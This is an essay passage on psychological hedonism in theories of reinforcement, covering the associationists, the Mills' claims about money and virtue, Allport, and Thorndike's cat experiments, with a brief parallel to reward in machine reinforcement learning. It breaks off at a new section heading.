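# Hedonism of the past and hedonism of the future in theories of reinforcement

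## Three ways pleasure can explain an action

Psychological hedonism is the claim that pleasure and the avoidance of pain ultimately explain all human motivation. Philosophers have argued about it since antiquity, and in the twentieth century some psychologists built a version of it into their theories of reinforcement, the strengthening of a response or a desire by what follows it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Hedonism* distinguishes it from ethical hedonism, the claim that only pleasure has value and only pain has negative value. A person can accept either claim without the other.

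The psychological claim is ambiguous, because the pleasure that explains an action may come before the action, during it or after it. Suppose, for example, that a woman walks to the same bakery each morning. One explanation is that she enjoyed the warm bread on her early visits, and the enjoyment strengthened her habit of going, or her wish to go. A second is that she finds the thought of the bakery pleasant this morning, more pleasant than the thought of staying in, and that is enough to make her go. A third is that she expects to enjoy the bread and goes in order to have that enjoyment.

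Hedonism of the past holds that people act as they do because pleasure followed similar acts or desires before, regardless of what they now aim at. Hedonism of the present holds that the pleasantness of a current thought or activity moves people to act. Hedonism of the future holds that people act to obtain pleasure they expect.

All of these explanations may be true of the woman at once, and on an ordinary morning nobody could tell by watching her which pleasure explained her visit to the shop. The explanations lead to different predictions when circumstances change. Suppose a new owner has taken over the shop and she knows that the bread is now poor. If she went only for the pleasure she expected, she no longer has a reason to go. If past enjoyment built the habit, she may still go out of habit, at least for a few days.

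### What she ultimately wants

Desires form chains. The woman wants to cross the road because she wants to reach the bakery, and she wants to reach the bakery because she wants the bread. Her desire to cross the road is instrumental, meaning she has it only because she believes crossing will serve another desire. A chain ends in an ultimate desire, which a person has for its own sake. Much of the debate over hedonism is about which desires are ultimate.

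For a hedonist of the future, a person's reasons for acting always end in the desire for pleasure. Someone wants bread because she believes it will give her pleasure, and she wants the pleasure for no further reason. Duncker (1941), in *On Pleasure, Emotion, and Striving*, observes with some surprise that the sharpest modern statement of this view comes from Kant, who wanted to keep pleasure out of ethics altogether. A man who wants money to spend does not care whether the gold came from a mountain or from river sand. Kant thought that someone who cares only for enjoyment similarly does not care where it comes from, only how much there is and how long it lasts.

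On this view, anything that gives equal pleasure should do equally well. Duncker, a psychologist at Swarthmore College, has an imaginary hedonist argue from the case of a little girl who was crying because she could not go on a ride, then took a piece of candy and was happy again. If the woman is like the girl, a café nearer home should satisfy her as well as the bakery does, and so should a hot bath.

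Hedonism of the past has no such implication. The pleasure that followed her first visits helps explain how she came to want what she now wants, but it doesn't settle what that is. She may want the bread for its own sake, want a few words with the baker, or want to keep a neighbour's shop in business. Pleasure could have strengthened any of these desires. It could also have strengthened a desire for pleasure, in which case hedonism of the past and hedonism of the future would both be true of her. John Stuart Mill thought that people come to want money and virtue for their own sake through a similar history. *Two Types of Psychological Hedonism* (Garson, 2016) distinguishes the claim that all ultimate desires are about one's own pleasure or pain from the claim that pleasure and pain reinforce ultimate desires, whatever those desires are about.

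Hedonism of the present is harder to classify because, as the psychologist William McDougall pointed out in *An Introduction to Social Psychology*, it can be stated in two ways. In the mechanical version, the feeling that accompanies an activity simply prolongs or alters it. The person need not be aiming at the feeling, so this version, like hedonism of the past, leaves open what she ultimately desires. In the other version, present pleasure prompts her to try to prolong and increase it. She is then acting for the sake of future pleasure, even if it is only seconds away, so this version is a short-range hedonism of the future. Hedonism settles what a person ultimately desires only when the theorist claims that she acts to get pleasure she expects.

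How pleasure explains an action also depends on what pleasure is. Philosophers divide roughly into those who think it is a feeling and those who explain it by an attitude, such as favouring or wanting. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites Heathwood's account as an example of the second approach. On this account, a sensory pleasure is a sensation that a person has while believing that she has it and desiring to have it. If that is right, pleasure already involves a desire. A hedonist of the future who says that the woman wants the taste of warm bread because it is pleasant then risks saying that she wants it because she wants it. Hedonists who treat pleasure as a feeling avoid this difficulty, but they have to identify a feeling common to the pleasures of a poem and a warm bath.

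### Bentham's two masters

Jeremy Bentham began *An Introduction to the Principles of Morals and Legislation* with what is probably the best-known statement of hedonism. He wrote that nature has placed mankind "under the governance of two sovereign masters, pain, and pleasure", which alone show people what they ought to do and also "determine what we shall do". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reads the "ought" as ethical hedonism and the "shall" as psychological hedonism.

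Governance, however, can work in more than one way. An employer can govern a servant through the wages the servant hopes to collect on Friday, or through years of past payment and scolding, which have left the servant with habits and loyalties that no longer depend on expecting wages. In both cases we could say that the employer determines what the servant does. Likewise, pleasure could govern the woman because she seeks it, or because past pleasure made her someone who seeks bread. Readers usually take Bentham to mean the pleasure we seek, and the rest of his book may support this reading, but his opening sentences fit either one. The modern formula that only pleasure and pain "move us" is no clearer on this point.

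### Where the names come from

Two of the three labels were in print by 1930. Two contributors to Murchison's *Psychologies of 1930* (1930), a collection in which members of rival schools set out their positions, used the phrase "hedonism of the past." Leonard Troland of Harvard applied it to his own theory. He wrote that earlier hedonists had stressed either anticipated or present happiness as what determines action, whereas he put "the whole burden of determination upon past affection" ("affection" was the psychologists' word for pleasantness and unpleasantness). McDougall, then at Duke University, used the phrase disparagingly of Troland and of Edward Thorndike, who held that satisfaction stamps in the responses that lead to it.

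McDougall's chapter, which he later reprinted in his textbook, also uses the term "hedonism of the present". He kept an older name, "traditional psychological hedonism", for the view that people act to attain foreseen pleasure or avoid foreseen pain. "Hedonism of the future" is the obvious term to add to the other two, and Troland came close to using it when he explained "anticipated" happiness with the word "future" in brackets.

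It is uncertain who coined this set of terms. Troland put "hedonism of the past" in inverted commas in 1930, so he may have been repeating a phrase already in use, perhaps his own from *The fundamentals of human motivation* (1928). In a 1941 footnote, Duncker used McDougall's "hedonism of the present" for something McDougall accepted, that pleasure helps to sustain a striving once it is under way. Duncker thought this concession made McDougall's theory less consistent and, to the same extent, truer to the facts.

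Troland's reason for looking backwards was a general one about science. Causes come before their effects, and a pleasure that has not yet happened cannot push anyone out of the door. (A hedonist of the future has a ready answer, which is that the expectation exists now even if the pleasure does not.) He worked the idea out in some detail in his chapter for Murchison. Let *a* be the pleasantness of a moment, negative if the moment is unpleasant, and let *c* be the conductance of the connections then active in the part of the cortex tied to consciousness: roughly, how readily a given stimulus leads to a given response. Troland's hypothesis was that

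*a* = *k* · d*c*/d*t*

with *k* a constant. A moment is pleasant, in other words, while the active connections are growing stronger, and unpleasant while they are growing weaker. Adding up the pleasantness over a stretch of time gives

*A* = ∫ *a* d*t* = *k*(*c*₁ − *c*₀)

where *c*₀ and *c*₁ are the conductances at the start and the end. The total pleasure in the interval is proportional to the net change in conductance. Twenty good mornings at the bakery and two disappointing ones leave the woman with a strong connection between eight o'clock and the walk, and this accumulated strength is what sends her out. Her feeling today shows only whether the connection is gaining or losing. Her expectations matter too, since they make some choices more likely than others, but past experience has formed them as well. All this was conjecture about the brain. Its value here is that it makes hedonism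 of the past precise: the history of pleasure enters the equations, and the object of her desire does not appear in them anywhere.

The theory can therefore explain why some people choose against their own pleasure. Troland held that a man's past pleasures may lead him to make a decision that is unpleasant now and promises no pleasure later, and he thought this explained the choices of both Joan of Arc and Edgar Allan Poe.

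People sometimes act while clearly foreseeing that they will get more pain than pleasure from it. This is a serious problem for hedonism of the future, and it was McDougall's main reason for rejecting the theory. He also argued that most animals can hardly have the foresight the theory requires, so it would separate human from animal action where evolution suggests continuity. Duncker illustrates the first objection with an atheist who shoots a dictator to save his nation, certain that he will die for it and expecting no reward after death. A determined hedonist can reply that the man acts to escape the misery of having done nothing. That may be true, but the reply needs some evidence besides the theory it is meant to defend.

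Hedonism of the past avoids both of McDougall's objections, but it avoids the first a little too easily. Without a record of someone's earlier pleasures, one can always suppose that the right ones occurred. Troland's remark about Joan of Arc shows that her conduct is compatible with his theory, but not that past pleasure produced it.

McDougall's alternative, which he called hormic psychology, holds that animals and people strive for certain goals by nature, and that pleasure comes from getting closer to those goals. The woman enjoys the bread only because she was hungry. This reverses the order of explanation in Troland's theory, where pleasure produces the settled tendency to act.

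Some behaviour does seem to aim at pleasure itself. Duncker's hedonist cites the gourmet who works up an appetite in order to satisfy it, and a boy who would stick one leg out of bed on cold nights because he so liked the feeling of it getting warm again. It is difficult to describe what the boy does without mentioning a pleasure that he expects and acts to get. Duncker refused to choose between the hedonist's cases and those of the other side because none of them contradicts any other, and that seems right. Past pleasures may have shaped both the boy and the assassin, but knowing this would not tell us that the boy wants a pleasure and the assassin wants his country saved.

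### The same question about machines

Reinforcement learning is a way of training artificial agents, from programs that play games to the language models behind chatbots. The agent's policy, often a neural network, determines what action it takes in each situation. After acting, the agent receives a reward, which in this field means a number that scores its behaviour, such as a point for winning a game or giving a correct answer. A training algorithm uses these scores to change the policy so that higher-scoring behaviour becomes more likely. After many rounds, the agent usually scores much better. Training works the same way whether or not the reward feels like anything to the agent.

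Past reward helps to explain what an agent trained by reward does, because the algorithm used that reward to change the agent's policy. Reward here plays the role that a hedonist of the past gives to pleasure. It is much less clear whether the agent also aims at future reward, as a hedonist of the future would say we aim at future pleasure. Suppose engineers give a delivery robot one point for every parcel it brings to the right door. By the end of training, the robot might be aiming to deliver parcels, it might be aiming at points and delivering parcels as a means to them, or it might have only a set of trained responses and no real aim. All three robots could behave alike as long as every delivery earns a point.

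## How money and virtue come to be wanted for themselves

A miser wants money but will not spend it. Money is useful only for what it buys, so he seems to have turned a means into an end. British philosophers of the eighteenth and nineteenth centuries often used him to explain how people come to want new things for their own sake. They explained this by association. When two ideas often occur together, each comes to call up the other, and something that has accompanied pleasure for long enough becomes attractive in its own right.

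### Gay's resting places

John Gay, an obscure clergyman, worked out in 1731 how money and virtue come to be wanted for themselves. He taught briefly at Cambridge and spent most of his life as pastor of a country parish (Schneewind, 2012, *John Gay*). His essay on the basis of virtue appeared at the front of the English translation of King's *An Essay on the Origin of Evil* and was partly a reply to the philosopher Francis Hutcheson. Hutcheson held that people instinctively approve of good actions, through a moral sense, and instinctively care about others, through public affections.

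Gay agreed with Hutcheson that most people approve of virtue without being able to say why, and that some pursue it even when it plainly makes them less happy. But he thought that calling these tendencies instincts avoided the work of explaining them. He asked why nobody had also proposed a "Pecuniary Sense", since some people love money as much as others love virtue.

He started from a simple hedonism of the future. He held that people can foresee pleasure and pain, that they pursue only pleasure for its own sake, and that they call other things good because they expect them to produce pleasure. He acknowledged a difficulty with this view. A man can't act on a consideration that has never occurred to him. The advantages of gratitude may show why a man ought to be grateful, but they can't explain why he is grateful if he has never thought about them.

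Gay replied that someone deciding what to do stops at something he has long taken to be a means to his own happiness, rather than tracing every action forward to that happiness. Someone following an argument likewise stops at a proposition he already accepts, rather than tracing every proposition back to an axiom. Gay called these stopping points "resting places" and thought we need them because we can consider only a few things at once. After long use we forget why we chose them and mistake them for first principles.

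Gay's main example was money. A man notices that money brings him many advantages. The thought of having it becomes pleasant, so he wants it, works for it, enjoys getting it and then wants to keep it. In time he stops thinking about the things it buys. The idea of money once led him to the idea of happiness by way of food, clothes and a warm house, but now it leads there directly. Gay added that this connection can remain long after money has stopped doing the man any good.

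It is unclear what the man wants in the end. He may now expect pleasure from owning money, where he used to expect it from spending. In that case pleasure is still his ultimate end, and hedonism of the future is still true of him. Or he may want the money for itself, and pleasure explains only how he came to want it. Gay's wording supports both readings. He wrote that such people join money and happiness "immediately together", which sounds like an expectation. But he also wrote that they make having money their ultimate end, and that some of them sell their happiness for it, which nobody would knowingly do if happiness were their only ultimate end.

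Association can also produce feelings that serve no purpose. A man who is used to hitting back at people feels the same resentment towards a stone that has hurt him. When two men compete for the same thing, one's success means the other's loss, and years later each is still pained by news that the other is doing well. Gay thought this was the origin of envy. The envious man's feeling can't be only a means to winning, because it continues after the competition has ended.

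Gay also thought that we pick up many, perhaps most, of our associations from other people. A son often inherits his father's vices and political party as well as his estate. Someone who loves money because his father did may never have had much pleasure from it himself, which is awkward for a strict hedonism of the past. Gay could answer that imitation is itself rewarding, since we copy people whose esteem we want. But then the pleasure that shaped the son's desire for money came from pleasing his father and had little to do with money itself.

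### Hartley and James Mill

David Hartley, a physician, took up Gay's suggestion and applied it to the whole mind in *Observations on Man* (1749). John Stuart Mill later credited Gay with the original conjecture and Hartley with first seeing clearly that association could explain the more complex states of mind, in his preface to *Analysis of the Phenomena of the Human Mind*. Like Gay, Hartley thought that the love of money grows out of the pleasures money has bought, but he was more hopeful about where the process leads. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on Hartley, he thought that a person's "primary pursuit" can shift as her sympathy for others grows, and that she then judges her own interest differently. If so, we can't explain a whole life by saying that the person pursued her own interest throughout, because association kept changing what her interest was.

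Hartley's book made little impression at the time. James Mill, John Stuart's father and Bentham's ally, revived the theory in the two-volume *Analysis*, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *James Mill* dates to 1829. Gay had explained how a man could come to want money for itself, but not why he would want it more than any of the things it buys. James Mill addressed this in the book's section *The Remote Causes of Pleasurable and Painful Sensations*. He argued that food brings to mind pleasures of only one class, whereas money brings to mind pleasures of almost every class. He thought this was why nobody had considered our affection for food worth a name, even though the pleasures of eating may be worth more, as a class, than any others. An object associated with a hundred times as many pleasures, he wrote, is "of course a hundred times more interesting".

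James Mill's arithmetic is too simple, since it ignores how intense the pleasures were and how often each one followed. It also predicts too many misers, because nearly everyone gets most of their pleasures with the help of money, yet few people become unable to spend it. But he was right that there was something to explain. If the love of money got its strength only from the desire for bread or a warm coat, it could never be stronger than that desire.

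He also explained more exactly how a pleasure leads to an action. The idea of the pleasure calls up the idea of its cause, then the cause of that cause, until the train of ideas reaches something the person can do. For the woman who walks to the bakery each morning, the taste of bread calls up the bread, the bread calls up the shop, and the shop calls up the walk. James Mill called the whole train a motive. The train for money is very short. We associate money with so many pleasures that we no longer think of it as a cause of pleasure, and the idea of money seems to be the idea of a pleasure itself. The only link left is between money and the act that will bring in more of it.

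This account combines hedonism of the past with hedonism of the future. A motive begins with the idea of a pleasure to come, and past experience explains why that idea leads to one action rather than another. The combination works well enough for most motives but less well for the miser's. The pleasures that used to come first in his train of ideas have merged into the idea of money, so it is hard to say whether he is still thinking of a pleasure at all.

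### Money and virtue as parts of happiness

John Stuart Mill argued in *Utilitarianism* (1863) that the only evidence that anything is desirable is that people actually desire it. To show that happiness is the only thing desirable as an end, he therefore had to show that people desire nothing else as an end, so what the miser wants mattered to his argument. He admitted at once that, as we ordinarily use the words, people do desire other things as ends. He wrote that the desire for virtue is less common than the desire for happiness, but just as real.

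Mill used money to explain how something we first want as a means can come to be wanted for itself. In itself money is no more desirable than "any heap of glittering pebbles", and we first want it for the things it will buy. But the desire to have money is often stronger than the desire to use it, and may keep growing while the desires it once served fade. Mill thought the same was true of power and fame, except that these seem to give some immediate pleasure, which money does not. They are still so attractive mainly because they help us get everything else we want.

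Mill explained the desire for virtue in a similar way. He held that people originally wanted it only as a way to get pleasure and, especially, to avoid pain, but that through association they can come to want it for itself, as intensely as they want anything. He was glad of this because he thought life would be poor if we could enjoy only what we enjoyed at the start, and because acquired pleasures can last longer than the primitive ones and fill more of a life. He also thought that a love of money, power or fame often makes people a menace to others, while a disinterested love of virtue makes them a greater blessing to others than anything else does.

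So far this is a good statement of hedonism of the past. But Mill went on to say that when people want money or virtue for its own sake, they want it as "part of" their happiness, which he described as a concrete whole. He concluded that people desire nothing except happiness. That is a claim about what they aim at, and he needed it for his proof.

Mill's third claim was about the present. He thought that desiring a thing and finding it pleasant are the same psychological fact, and that we can desire a thing only to the degree that the idea of it is pleasant. We feel this pleasure now, when we think of the thing, and the thought need not be about pleasure. Mill moves between these claims without saying so, sometimes within a sentence. He wrote that people who love virtue for its own sake do so because the consciousness of it is a pleasure, or the consciousness of being without it is a pain,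 or both. That "because" could introduce their goal, what moves them at the moment, or what formed the desire and sustains it.

### Whether Mill can hold both

Suppose a shopkeeper finds that a customer has overpaid and runs after her with the change, although nobody would have known if he had kept it. If he did it for the pleasure of feeling honest, then honesty was a means to that pleasure. If he did it to be honest, or because the money was hers, then he was not after pleasure, even if he felt pleased afterwards. Mill seems to have to say either that people want virtue for itself, in which case happiness is not the only thing they want, or that they want it only for the pleasure.

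The best defence of Mill is that a part of something is not a means to it. For a woman who loves music, listening is part of her happiness, not a way to bring about some further state. Likewise, someone who wants a week in the mountains wants the walking as part of the week, and it would be odd to ask whether he wants the walking for itself or only for the sake of the week. Mill himself wrote that each ingredient of happiness is desirable in itself, and not only because it adds to a total. On this reading, the shopkeeper does want honesty for itself, and that desire is part of his desire for happiness.

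The defence works well for music, because enjoying music is itself pleasant. It works less well for money. Mill had earlier defined happiness as pleasure and the absence of pain, and a gold coin is neither. Henry Sidgwick, a later utilitarian, thought Mill had merely written loosely, which he considered pardonable in a book for a wide audience. Sidgwick took him to mean that these things are "sources" of pleasure, as Mill calls them in the same passage. The ordinary person values money only for what it buys, while the miser gets pleasure from just knowing he has it, without any thought of spending it.

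Sidgwick's reading makes Mill consistent, but it implies that the miser doesn't want his gold for itself. If he wants the pleasure of knowing that he is rich, the gold is only a means to that pleasure. We can test this reading by imagining that someone offers the miser a deal. Thieves will empty his vault tonight, but he will forget the conversation and die believing that the vault is full. A man who wanted only the pleasure of thinking himself rich would have no reason to object. I suspect most misers would object strongly.

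G. E. Moore was harsher in *Principia Ethica* (1903), where he found Mill's admissions about money and virtue in "naked and glaring contradiction" with the argument that pleasure is the only thing desirable because it is the only thing desired. He thought Mill tried to escape the contradiction by calling money a part of happiness, and that this could not work because coins can't be part of a feeling.

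A modern defender might reply that pleasure is an attitude. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes Fred Feldman's version, in which one kind of pleasure is simply being pleased that something is the case. If the shopkeeper is pleased that he was honest, the object of his pleasure is his honesty, and we don't have to look for a separate sensation that he was trying to produce. This brings Mill's two claims closer together. But Mill probably couldn't accept this view, since the encyclopedia lists him among the philosophers who took pleasure to be a feeling. The reply also leaves open whether the shopkeeper was honest in order to be pleased, because he could be pleased about his honesty without having acted for the sake of that pleasure.

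We could also broaden the word "happiness" to cover whatever a person wants for its own sake. It would then be true by definition that people want only happiness as an end, and even Duncker's assassin would be pursuing his own. Mill sometimes comes close to this. He said that whether people desire only what is pleasant to them is a question of fact, which we must settle by observing ourselves and others, but a few lines later he called desiring anything else a "physical and metaphysical impossibility". If desiring a thing and finding it pleasant are one fact with two names, observation cannot settle the question.

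Mill's preface to his father's book suggests why he may not have felt the difficulty. He compared the analysis of complex mental states to chemistry, which had shown that water is a compound of hydrogen and oxygen although it is very unlike either. A desire that grew out of many pleasures might be as unlike a desire for pleasure as water is unlike hydrogen, and then we couldn't tell from its history what it is a desire for. But Mill also pointed out that both gases are present in every particle of the water. His claim about virtue similarly requires that pleasure is still present in the desire as what the person wants, and we can't establish that from the desire's history.

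I think Mill can hold that pleasure formed our love of virtue and that we now love virtue for itself. These claims are compatible, and they are the more original part of the chapter. But he can't also hold that pleasure is all we ever want, unless "for itself" means less than it seems to. A miser learned to want money because it once brought him pleasure, but he now wants the money itself. If, as Mill's proof assumes, people's desire for something as an end is evidence that it is desirable as an end, then the miser is evidence that money is desirable as an end.

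### What we will from habit

Mill thought hardly anyone would deny that desire is always for pleasure or relief from pain, but he expected critics to object that people often act without desire. For example, a man of settled virtue carries out his purposes without thinking of any pleasure he will get from them. He continues even when he has become less able to enjoy things, or when the pains of continuing outweigh the pleasures.

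Mill agreed with all of this. He wrote that will grows out of desire but can become independent of it. We may then do something from habit that we no longer want to do, or want to do it only because we are used to willing it. Sometimes, he said, we act from habit without noticing until afterwards. Sometimes we knowingly act against our considered preference, as people with a harmful indulgence often do. And sometimes we act from habit for a purpose we still hold, as a man of settled virtue does.

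This is the clearest hedonism of the past in the chapter. Pleasure explains the action because it produced the desire from which the habit grew, but the agent neither expects pleasure nor needs to find the thought of the action pleasant. Mill's universal claim about pleasure therefore covers what people desire and not everything they do, so the woman who keeps walking to the bakery for a few days after the bread has gone bad is not a counterexample to it.

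Mill also turned the theory into advice. He thought the only way to strengthen a weak will to do right was to make the person want to be virtuous, by getting him to associate doing right with pleasure and doing wrong with pain. Once this has worked, the will "acts without any thought of either pleasure or pain". Mill wanted it to reach that stage because pleasant associations are not reliable enough, and only habit lets other people count on us and lets us count on ourselves. The teacher therefore uses pleasure to produce someone who does not act for the sake of pleasure. A hedonist can consistently recommend this if pleasure can shape an agent without becoming the agent's goal.

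On Mill's account, people desire virtue only in proportion to how pleasant they find the idea of it. This has the odd consequence that an old man whose capacity for pleasure has faded must desire virtue less than he did, even if he behaves better than ever. Mill would have to say that the man stays honest out of habit while caring about honesty less. That may be true of some people, but others in his position would say that they care about honesty as much as ever and just take less pleasure in it, which Mill's theory implies is impossible.

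### Poker chips and grapes

Experiments can test whether an acquired want outlasts the pleasure that produced it, and in the 1930s two psychologists came close to doing this with chimpanzees. In a study published in 1936, John Wolfe taught chimpanzees to put poker chips into a vending machine that gave out grapes, then let them earn the chips by lifting a weighted handle. They worked almost as readily for chips as for grapes. A white chip bought one grape, a blue chip bought two and a brass one bought nothing, and the chimpanzees learned to choose accordingly. When some chips bought food and others bought water, hungry chimpanzees tended to pick the food chips and thirsty ones the water chips.

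A year later John Cowles showed that chimpanzees would also learn new tasks, such as telling two positions or two colours apart, to earn chips. They had to collect several chips before they could exchange them for food. Immediate food worked somewhat better than chips, but chips worked better when the animals could exchange them for food than when they could not.

These experiments support the first half of Gay's story, since chimpanzees learned to work for an object that had meant nothing to them because it led to food. They don't show that the animals came to want the object for itself, as a miser wants money. Wolfe's chimpanzees lost interest in brass chips and preferred whichever kind suited their current need, as we would expect if they wanted chips for what they could get with them. To find out whether a chimpanzee wants chips for themselves, an experimenter would have to shut the vending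 machine permanently and see whether the animal kept collecting them.

Acquired rewards usually do fade under such conditions, a process psychologists call extinction. In an experiment described in 1938, B. F. Skinner accustomed hungry rats to a click that sounded whenever food arrived, then gave them a lever that produced the click but no food. The rats learned to press the lever, which showed that the click had become a reward, but after a while they stopped. Later work showed that extinction takes longer if the food had come only some of the time, but it still happens. These results count against Gay's suggestion that the connection stays in the mind after it has ceased in the world.

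The behavior of a rat whose lever has stopped producing food is weaker evidence than it might appear against the idea that a human miser wants money for itself. The miser's money keeps its value, and he knows he could buy a house with it tomorrow. A better comparison would be a miser whose government has withdrawn the currency and refuses to exchange the old notes. If he threw them away the next morning, we would have reason to doubt that he had ever wanted money for itself. He might still have wanted it for its power to buy things, which is different from wanting to buy them.

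### The workman who does more than he needs to

Gordon Allport, a psychologist at Harvard, argued in 1937 that adult motives become independent of their origins, which he called the functional autonomy of motives. One of his examples is a good workman who feels he has to do a job properly even though his income no longer depends on it and may even suffer. Another is a former sailor who longs for the sea, though he may first have gone to sea only to earn a living and may now be a wealthy banker. Allport accepted that such motives have a history but denied that the original need still drives them.

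Mill thought that only the will could outlast pleasure, by turning into habit, and that desire always needed a pleasant idea to sustain it. Allport went further and held that desire itself could continue without one. His opponents replied that he had overlooked the rewards people still get. Customers praise the workman, he enjoys his reputation, and he would be ashamed of a bad joint. The sailor enjoys his memories and the respect he gets for them. An observer who sees only that the wages have stopped may conclude that the motive has become independent, when other rewards have replaced the wages.

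This objection is probably correct in many cases, and Allport's examples don't rule it out. He also cited an experiment in which rats whose ears had been treated with an irritant kept scratching long after the irritation seemed to have gone, but scratching can itself irritate the skin. It is hard to know when the objector should give up. If we take away the workman's customers and he still planes the underside of the drawer, the objector can say he does it out of pride. If the workman says he takes no pride in it, the objector can say he does it to avoid the discomfort of stopping. The objection is worth making only if the objector names a particular reward that could be removed and predicts that the careful work will then decline.

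Suppose the prediction comes true, and a year after we take away the praise, the workman's joints are no better than anyone else's. We would then know that praise had been keeping his standards up, but not that he had been working for praise. He may have cared only about the joint, and praise may have kept him caring about it.

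## The law of effect and the strengthening of past responses

Gay and the two Mills used pleasure to explain how people come to want things. In the second half of the nineteenth century, Alexander Bain and Herbert Spencer used it to explain how an animal comes to repeat a useful movement it first made by accident. Bain, who wrote *The Emotions and the Will*, taught logic at Aberdeen and helped John Stuart Mill annotate his father's *Analysis*. Spencer, a philosopher, wanted to base psychology on evolution.

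Postman (1947), in *The History and Present Status of the Law of Effect*, summarises Spencer's and Bain's theories. A hungry animal makes various movements until one happens to bring it food. Spencer thought that the pleasure of success comes with a large discharge of nervous energy, which makes the nervous channels behind the successful movement more permeable. When the animal is next in the same situation, more of its energy flows through those channels, and after enough repetitions it makes the right movement at once. Bain similarly thought that pleasure raises an animal's vital energy, while pain lowers it and so blocks the movement that led to the pain.

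This requires only that the animal move a lot and feel pleasure at the right moment, not that it foresee anything. Bain still gave foresight some role, because he thought that once the link had formed, the mere idea of the pleasure could also set off the movement.

This kind of learning helps an animal only if the things it enjoys are good for it. Spencer thought that natural selection had made this mostly true. Animals that enjoyed poison and disliked food would have repeated the wrong movements and left few descendants, so in the surviving species pleasant things are mostly beneficial and unpleasant things mostly harmful. William James extended the argument, writing that if pleasure and pain had no influence on what animals do, it would be hard to see why burns don't feel delightful.

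Pleasure only roughly matches benefit, since people also enjoy overeating and getting drunk. The physiology was guesswork too. Postman knew of no evidence that pleasure generally raises nervous activity or that pain lowers it, and an animal in severe pain is often agitated.

### Hungry cats in boxes

Edward Thorndike brought the idea into the laboratory. *Animal Intelligence* (1911) reprinted experiments he had first published in June 1898, while a fellow at Columbia University. He was tired of anecdotes about clever pets. Dogs get lost all the time, he observed, but people write to a scientific magazine only when one finds its way from Brooklyn to Yonkers. The naturalist George Romanes had collected several reports of cats opening latched doors, and believed the cats had reasoned that a paw could do what a hand does.

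Thorndike built wooden boxes about twenty inches long and twelve inches high, put a very hungry cat inside one and left fish outside where the cat could see it. In the box he called A, a wire loop hung six inches above the floor near the door. A string ran from the loop over a pulley to the bolt, so a cat that clawed the loop, bit it or rubbed against it in the right way opened the door. In other boxes, the cat had to turn a button, press a lever or work a thumb latch.

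Most of the cats clawed, bit and squeezed at everything for eight or ten minutes without resting. They paid little attention to the fish and seemed mainly to want to get out. Eventually a cat hit the loop by accident, escaped and ate. Thorndike then put the cat back in the box and timed it again.

Thorndike's cat number 12 took 160 seconds to get out of box A the first time. Its next five times were 30, 90, 60, 15 and 28 seconds. By the seventeenth trial it got out in 8 seconds, and it never took more than 10 in the remaining trials, up to the twenty-fourth. Thorndike plotted such times as curves and found that they usually sloped down gradually, with many small reversals.

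Thorndike took the slope as evidence that the cats did not reason. A cat that had worked out how the door opened should have escaped immediately on every later trial, producing a sudden drop in the curve. He did find abrupt drops for very simple acts, but thought one lucky success could explain those. In the box with the thumb latch, two cats escaped several times and then failed to escape again. He concluded that the pleasure of escaping had gradually stamped in the successful movement, while the useless ones had died away.

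He even taught cats to escape by licking themselves. Whenever a cat in this box happened to lick itself he opened the way out, and eventually it would start licking as soon as he put it in. Licking has no sensible connection with doors, so the cats had nothing to understand. (The lick also shrank over time, until some cats barely turned their heads and stuck out their tongues.)

### Whether the cat thought of the fish

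The gradual learning curve doesn't show that the cat had no idea of the food. A cat could have a vivid idea of fish, want it badly and still improve slowly, because it didn't know which of its movements had opened the door. The curve is much better evidence of how the cat learned to open the door than of whether it had a goal in mind.

In one experiment, Thorndike repeatedly made three cats enter a box through its door, after which they let themselves out and ate fish. The cats began to go in on their own, the first on its eighteenth trip and the last on its thirty-seventh. He dropped three other cats into the box through a hole in the top. They escaped and ate in the same way, but after 50, 60 and 75 trials none of them had gone in by itself. All six had the same chance to connect the box with the fish. Thorndike inferred that the thought of the box, even with fish to follow, could not make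 a cat go in unless the cat had already made that movement itself.

The experiment is clever but not decisive, because it used only six cats and falling through the roof may have deterred three of them. Thorndike had better support from trials in which he used an animal's paw to work the mechanism. Cats that had failed to find the movement themselves did not learn it this way, however often they got fish afterwards.

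Another of Thorndike's experiments suggested that cats might recall past events. Every two minutes he clapped four times and said "I must feed those cats", and ten seconds later he carried fish to the front of their cage, where they climbed up to get it. After thirty to sixty trials the cats climbed before he moved. Thorndike thought the signal probably reminded them of what he was about to do, although he admitted that it might have become linked directly to climbing. He came to believe that animals have images and memories, mostly confined to narrow practical matters, but he denied that cats needed them to learn their way out of a box.

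### The law of 1911

In a later chapter of the same book, Thorndike turned these results into a general law of learning, which he called the law of effect. According to this law, when an animal makes several responses to the same situation, those accompanied or closely followed by satisfaction become, other things being equal, more firmly connected with the situation, and the animal is more likely to make them when the situation recurs. Responses accompanied or closely followed by discomfort become less firmly connected with it and less likely. The greater the satisfaction or discomfort, the larger the change. Thorndike also proposed a law of exercise, according to which repetition strengthens a connection.

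Thorndike's law of effect applied only when other things were equal, including the delay between a response and its effect. He imagined four boxes in which the door opened one, five, fifty or five hundred seconds after a cat turned a button. He expected the cat to learn fastest in the first box and almost certainly never to learn in the last. Attention also mattered. A cat intent on clawing at a gap would learn little from pushing a button with its nose.

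The law is a hedonism of the past because it connects a response only with the situation before it. Satisfaction strengthens this connection but does not become part of it. When cat 12 claws the loop on its twentieth trial, the sight of the box produces the clawing because of the fish the cat ate on earlier trials, not the fish it is about to eat. Thorndike noticed that cats would claw at a loop when the door was already open, although an animal acting only to get out would have walked through it. They would also paw at the place where a loop used to hang. Policy gradients, which make an artificial agent's rewarded actions more probable, are a formal descendant of this law.

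Thorndike applied the law to people too, so he had to explain why we so often do a thing after thinking of it. James Mill had thought that the idea of a pleasure calls up the idea of its cause, and so on back through the chain of causes to the act. Thorndike replied that an idea produces an act only if use or reward has already connected the two. A child may willingly think about getting up and still lie there. The thought "I will get up" begins to produce the act only after parents have arranged matters so that getting up is more satisfying than staying in bed. On this view a person can think of a coming pleasure, but the thought is one more stimulus, and past effects determine how she responds to it.

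One of Thorndike's own examples is hard to explain by the strengthening of past responses alone. He asked the reader to do something new, such as putting the left middle finger on the upper right-hand corner of the page. Most people can do it at once. Thorndike argued that the idea prompts various movements, and that it works mainly because we remain dissatisfied until the finger gets there. But if an idea can determine what will satisfy us, it does much of what we expect a goal to do. The reader keeps adjusting her hand until its position matches the idea. Past reward may explain how she learned to do this, but she now seems to be aiming at a result.

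### Effect without affect

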